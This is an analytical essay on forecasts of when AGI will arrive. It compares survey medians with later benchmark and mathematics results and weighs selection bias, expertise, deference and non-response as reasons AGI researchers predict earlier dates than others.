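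Definitions only partly explain these differences. The Automated Coder is a narrower achievement than AGI, so its dates should be earlier. But the AI 2025 respondents gave the earliest date for AGI-like systems even though their milestone was the hardest. They used the strict version of HLMI from the AI Impacts surveys, which Epoch AI takes to include physical tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes it as covering only cognitive tasks. Even on that reading, "every task" and "more cheaply" are stricter than LEAP's 90% of tasks at up to five times the cost. Metaculus's definition is harder to compare because it requires robotics but not the ability to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas.

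If LEAP's experts allowed five years for their colleagues to agree, their date for AGI itself would be about 2052, still 19 years after the Metaculus date. Using the conditional median of 2050, which ignores the chance that agreement never comes, the same allowance gives 2045 and a gap of 12 years. The remaining gap seems to be between one and two decades, roughly the same as in public predictions made before 2012. The question's format doesn't explain the gap either, since LEAP's panellists named years for given probabilities, which usually produces early dates.

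### How the AI 2025 respondents scored

A gap of this size could mean that people who follow AGI see something others miss, or that they are biased. Only resolved questions can help to tell these apart. The AI 2025 respondents forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared their medians with the results:

| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result |
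|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
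| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

This is a good record for a group that outsiders might expect to exaggerate. The median forecast was too high on one benchmark and too low on two, and it underestimated revenue by almost half. Its one clear overestimate was of public concern. The FrontierMath result makes the group look a little more accurate than it was. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the top score to 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards.

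Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the five benchmarks just as well as those who expected it by 2030. The later group had a mean score of +0.059 and the earlier group -0.014, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about -6 to 2. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The earlier group did tend to predict higher benchmark scores, at least on FrontierMath, but they were no more accurate overall. These results are a problem for the AI Futures Project's remark that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" put the world on track for HLMI in 2030.

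This is a comparison within a narrow range, however. Nine in ten respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so a "later" date here usually means the 2030s, and hardly anyone held the views of a typical LEAP expert. (Lifland, who has short timelines himself, also decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method, though most of the outcomes are published numbers.)

Two people can also predict the same benchmark scores and still disagree about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. An important difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores show about progress towards HLMI. If Erdil is right that they show little, a forecaster could predict every score in the table correctly and still be wrong about AGI by thirty years.

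### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

LEAP's panellists did worse on similar questions. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. A reader of the post pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of only 15. But experts and superforecasters in the Institute's 2022 tournament had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

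In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. He gives 53% as the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025, which is even further above the experts' forecast than the Institute's figure.

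The FrontierMath benchmark allows a nearly direct comparison, and people who follow AGI closely were much more accurate on it than a broad panel of experts. AI 2025 respondents correctly predicted a best score of 40% by the end of 2025. LEAP's experts answered some months later, with more information, but their median forecast for 2030 was 75%, and the public's was 50%. The best score reached 94% in September 2026. Todd, a LEAP panellist with fairly short timelines, had predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and was still more bullish than most of the panel.

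Todd is not a neutral judge, because the finding that almost everyone was too slow supports his own argument, made in March 2025, that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he also grades his own forecasts, and reports that his two clear misses were both much too slow. He reports a success for the cautious side as well, since most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

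*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that their quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they revised to about 75% in July 2026. At 75%, a development that the scenario places 12 months ahead takes 16. They were grading their own work, but they still found it too fast overall. On revenue, the scenario was too low. It had the largest AI company earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. They had also meant the scenario as the single most likely course of events, which they expected to run ahead of their median forecasts. Even with its overly fast pace, the scenario was closer to events than most of the panel medians.

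### Mathematics

Few forecasters expected AI to solve major open problems as quickly as it has. LEAP's panellists were asked in August and September 2025 about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions in mathematics of which only one had been solved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

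According to Todd, AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid motion, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Events given a 10% chance sometimes happen, so a single surprise is weak evidence of poor calibration. Some of the low forecasts also had little to do with AI. Several panellists pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which they thought made 2027 nearly impossible whatever the technology could do. Every group gave much the same odds, so the solution is not evidence that any group forecasts better than the others. It does count in favour of the quarter of experts who had put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more. Many of those who gave high forecasts cited a January 2025 statement by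 the head of Google DeepMind that his company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems.

Mainstream researchers had predicted a later date. In the December 2024 wave of the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054, as Todd reports. Enthusiasts did not necessarily do well either. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered, and they were forecasting something harder, since the AI had to work independently and the proof had to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

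### Older milestones

The AI Impacts surveys include many smaller milestones, and AI has reached some of them earlier than forecast. Researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to be able to write simple Python code by around 2027. A year later the estimate was 2025. 80,000 Hours judges that AI could arguably do it in 2023 and definitely by 2024, so the 2022 forecast, made five years ahead, was at least three years too late. By the time of the 2023 forecast, AI could already do it or was close. The journal version of the 2023 survey, by Grace and colleagues, lists building a payment processing site among the tasks with at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. Coding agents can do that now, so the forecast was somewhat late or about right, depending on when one thinks they first managed it.

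Forecasts from the early AGI conferences are harder to check, because few named an event that has clearly happened. The one that comes closest is the AGI-09 attendees' median forecast of 2040 for passing the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, reported an experiment in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge held two five-minute text conversations at the same time, one with a person and one with a machine, then decided which was which. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

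The AGI-09 milestone was an hour's conversation, and Jones and Bergen's result shows only that AI passed an easier test early. If that result counted as reaching the milestone, the attendees' forecast was 15 years too late, even though critics regarded them as the optimists. The result doesn't settle when AI will pass the harder test. The good record of the AI 2025 respondents isn't evidence that the AGI-09 attendees were reliable either. The attendees made their forecasts three years before deep learning took over the field, while the AI 2025 respondents mostly came through social media and a newsletter and could see current benchmark scores.

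## Selection, expertise and other explanations of the gap

AGI researchers could give earlier dates than other AI researchers even if both groups knew exactly the same things. People choose what to work on, and someone who expects AGI in 20 years has more reason to work on it than someone who expects it in 100. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* builds the argument on two premises:

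1. People's timelines depend partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism or their understanding of the history of technology.
2. People who expect AGI soon are likelier to enter the field.

If both are true, the AGI field has more than its share of people whose temperament or reading of history leads them to forecast early dates, and its median forecast will be earlier than its members' knowledge justifies. The same reasoning applies to AI researchers in general, because people who are hopeful about AI are probably more likely to enter the field. This reasoning applies only to forecasts that rest on personal judgement, but most AI forecasts do.

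The first premise is hard to doubt. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. The second premise is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because none of the surveys described so far collected people's forecasts before they chose a field.

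Selection could produce the gap without any optimism. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an online essay, argues that perfectly rational people will still come across different evidence. Those whose evidence favours a field's premises will see more value in studying it, so the field fills up with believers. In one survey of philosophers, 70% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents. A commenter objected that fully rational people who knew each other to be rational would end up agreeing. The author replied that this would require them to share every belief faster than they formed new ones. On this argument, AGI researchers have real evidence for short timelines, but it is an unrepresentative part of what the whole field knows.

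### Ten equally informed researchers

Suppose ten equally informed researchers expect AI in 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80, 100 and 150 years. Their median is 45 years. Now let those with the shortest timelines leave to form an AGI field:

| Who forms the AGI field | AGI median | Median of the rest | Gap | AGI field earlier than 45 by | Rest later than 45 by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earliest one | 10 | 50 | 40 | 35 | 5 |
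| The earliest four | 17.5 | 70 | 52.5 | 27.5 | 25 |
| The earliest eight | 35 | 125 | 90 | 10 | 80 |

Nobody has learned anything or changed their mind, yet a gap of decades appears in every row.

AI Impacts also claims that this bias is probably no larger than the gap itself, which is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. This holds in the example because the table measures error from the ten researchers' own median, so the two groups' errors add up to the gap and neither can exceed it. Errors measured from the actual date can be larger. If AI takes 90 years, the AGI field of four is 72.5 years too early, which is more than the gap, and the rest are 20 years too early. If AI takes 15 years, the AGI field is 2.5 years too late and the rest are 55 years too late. The limit therefore applies only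 to the error that selection creates between the groups, and assumes that they share no error. Selection into AI as a whole would produce a shared error.

The limit also assumes that nothing makes AGI researchers' dates later. Suppose selection makes their dates 30 years too early, but trying to build AGI teaches them how hard it is and adds ten years. The observed gap would then be 20 years, which is smaller than the selection bias. AI Impacts saw few reasons to expect effects that make dates later, though it acknowledged that expertise could shift them in either direction.

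The other claim is that most of the bias lies in the AGI field, because it is much the smaller group. If the gap is measured between mean forecasts, the AGI field's share of the gap equals the other group's share of the people. So if one of ten researchers leaves to work on AGI, the AGI field accounts for 90% of the gap, but if four leave it accounts for 60%, and if eight leave, 20%. The claim was reasonable in the early 2010s, when AGI researchers were a small minority. It is weaker now, because the people outside the AGI field become more unusual as more researchers work towards AGI. Grace and colleagues note that OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic all aim to build general human-level or transformative AI.

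None of this distorts a survey that samples everyone in proportion. A survey of all ten researchers gives 45 years regardless of who calls themselves an AGI researcher, but a survey of the four AGI researchers and only two of the others, say those who expect AI in 60 and 80 years, gives 25. Early collections of forecasts did over-represent AGI researchers. Of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded, 80% were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those at AGI researchers in particular. Surveys that invite authors from the main AI conferences largely avoid the problem, because they invite AGI researchers roughly in proportion to their share of authors.

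### Knowledge, planning and incentives

The AGI researchers may be right. Grace suggests that they could be close enough to the work to see AGI coming, while this information takes time to reach everyone else. Other AI researchers, who are partly informed, would then give dates between those of AGI researchers and those of the public. The predictions made in public mostly follow that order, but the futurists who made some of them, and the readers in Walsh's survey, had short timelines without being closer to the work.

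Experience within AI doesn't seem to shorten timelines either. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found that neither years in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on HLMI forecasts. This is weak evidence, because each comparison included just over 200 people and a long career in AI may teach someone little about AGI. The scored forecasts are better evidence for the expertise explanation, because people who follow AGI closely predicted benchmark results more accurately than a broad panel.

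The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, may also make AGI researchers' timelines too short. It can directly affect only people who are trying to build AGI. Most Metaculus forecasters presumably are not, so it would explain their early dates only if they got those dates from people who are.

Some people have a financial reason to predict AGI soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the companies investing most in AI often make the boldest claims about timelines, so their spending is not independent support for their forecasts. They may also spend because they fear falling behind a competitor. In Todd's comparison, company leaders' forecasts were mostly only a little too optimistic, which suggests that incentives did not lead to gross exaggeration. But those forecasts were about near-term progress,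 and a leader could be honest about the next six months and still exaggerate about AGI.

Grace hoped that the shape of the forecasts might separate some of these causes. She plotted the share of each group that expected AI by each date, and considered what the AGI researchers' curve would look like under three explanations. The last column applies her idea to the ten researchers:

| Explanation | Expected curve for AGI researchers | In the example |
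|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | The AI researchers' curve with every wait cut by the same fraction | All ten waits halved: 5 to 75 years, median 22.5 |
| Selection | The early part of the AI researchers' curve, or the whole curve with extra weight on early dates | The earliest four: 10 to 30 years, median 17.5 |
| Expertise | A narrower band, or no dates that informed people would rule out | Perhaps 15 to 25 years, median 20 |

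The medians are within five years of each other. The late ends of the curves differ more, but with only 13 AGI researchers in the data, one or two people determine the shape of the late end. Selection that merely favours early dates would also leave a few late ones. Grace concluded that all three explanations roughly fit the data and that she couldn't infer much from the curves.

Other evidence is ambiguous in the same way. In the public predictions, the two groups differed far more in their latest dates than in their earliest, as selection would produce. But the same pattern would appear if one group simply halved every wait, since that takes five years off a 10-year forecast and 75 years off a 150-year one. In the 2018 conference survey, HLAI attendees forecast waits about half as long as other attendees did on four of the five milestones. This resembles the effect of the planning fallacy,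 but the regression would express a difference from any cause as a fraction.

### Shared opinions and the predictor's age

People who talk to each other about AGI may also adopt each other's dates. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports on an October 2022 survey of 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites where people often discuss AGI. Asked whom they defer to most, second most and third most on timelines, respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose median date that year was 2040.

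The survey may understate how much people defer. Anyone could respond, and people with their own views may have been the most eager to do so. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, the post that advertised the survey, assumes that most people don't have time to form their own views. Someone who defers to a friend may also be repeating a date the friend got from Cotra.

Deference can make forecasts earlier or later, depending on whom people defer to. If the four AGI researchers in the example all adopt the first one's date, their median falls to 10 years, and if they all adopt the fourth one's, it rises to 30. In both cases the four answers reflect only one person's judgement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

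Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, suspect that this happened on a larger scale. The science fiction author Vernor Vinge and later Kurzweil popularised the idea that technological progress keeps accelerating towards superhuman intelligence. Fisher and Severini think this idea probably shaped the expert surveys of the early 2010s, which Nick Bostrom then used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to argue that human-level AI might arrive by mid-century. In their view, the surveys made the old idea seem scientifically credible. They infer the idea's influence on the surveys from how common such thinking was in the AI community, but do not measure it.

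Wishful thinking about living to see AI seems to play little part. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that, in the public predictions, people's ages were almost unrelated to how far away they thought AI was. *AI timeline predictions*, an earlier look at the same collection, roughly estimated that most predictors expected AI before their own deaths. But a young person who expects AI in 20 or 30 years will also expect to be alive for it, whatever their reasons for the date.

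### Biases among mainstream researchers

The selection argument also implies that people who stay outside the AGI field will give dates that are too late. Professional caution could make their dates later still. Goertzel wrote in 2007 that the vast majority of academic and industry AI researchers were deeply sceptical of the optimism in Kurzweil's work. Fisher and Severini say that academics have long been reluctant to discuss very long-run technological change, and that the firmest sceptics are often unwilling to discuss AGI at all.

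Their scepticism may be justified, and Goertzel is not neutral, since he works on AGI. Caution can also shift a survey's median in either direction. The median becomes later when researchers give later dates than they believe in order to seem sensible, but it may become earlier if those with the longest timelines refuse to answer. Fisher and Severini raise the problem of refusals in Müller and Bostrom's poll.

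Most mainstream researchers have also not thought deeply about the question. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would be developed. Grace and colleagues use this figure to argue that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. The figure supports that argument, but it also means that the researchers' date of 2047 comes mostly from people with no particular interest in the subject. The whole survey, which also covered risks and social effects, took an estimated median of 16 minutes.

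To keep opinions from determining who responded, Grace and her colleagues offered $50, sent at least four reminders, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Still, only 15% of the people they contacted took part. The team compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

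Most of these traits had no significant association with views about HLMI. Only region was significantly associated with timing. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Because they were also less likely to respond, the survey's date is slightly too late. About 39% of the respondents in the regional comparison had studied in Asia. If their true share is 46%, correcting for it would make the average date less than a year earlier.

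Critics have mostly worried about a different bias, that people concerned about AI risk were more likely to respond. In an October 2025 AI Impacts FAQ, Grace replied that AI safety researchers probably do respond more often, but that they make up at most about a tenth of the sample. Only around 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. Some people do refuse because of their opinions. Twelve people gave a reason when invited to explain why they declined the 2024 survey, and two of them cited harm they expected from such research.

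Her most persuasive check was to keep only respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that worried researchers didn't produce the risk figure. It is weaker evidence about timelines, because people who agree on the risk could still differ on the date. Demographic checks can't rule out a difference of opinion either, since two researchers of the same age, region and seniority may give dates fifty years apart.

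### Whether knowing AI makes someone an expert on AGI

Even a representative survey of AI researchers might be a poor guide to AGI. Fisher and Severini argue that because AGI does not exist yet, detailed knowledge of current systems doesn't establish anything certain about it. They think people disagree about its arrival mainly because of different beliefs about history and technology: whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether progress will keep accelerating. Kurzweil, for instance, expects exponential growth to continue, while the forecaster Theodore Modis expects it to level off in an S-curve. Technical training doesn't settle which of them is right, so Fisher and Severini want historians, philosophers and political theorists to join the debate.

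*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that AI researchers know the subject and superforecasters know how to forecast, but that there is no empirical basis for deciding which skill matters more in forecasting AGI. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* says that experts can predict some things extremely well, such as the outcomes of chemical reactions, but that AI timelines resemble the subjects they predict badly.

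Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers are not expert forecasters. But they argue that researchers are still among the people best placed to make an educated guess, because they know the technology and how it has progressed, and that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. Grace adds in the FAQ that policymakers have to rely on somebody's guess, because every decision about AI depends on assumptions about its future.

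This reply seems mostly right. Fisher and Severini show that knowledge of current AI can't provide certainty, but a forecaster who gives a 50% date doesn't claim certainty. They also draw on a point Bostrom made in 2009, when AI systems could do very little of what AGI would have to do. Current systems can do much more of it, so knowing them well should now help more. Their objection also applies to long timelines. Modis once used an S-curve to predict that internet use would level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%. The reply is weaker where it relies on averages. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but if most researchers are wrong in the same direction, surveying more of them won't correct the error.
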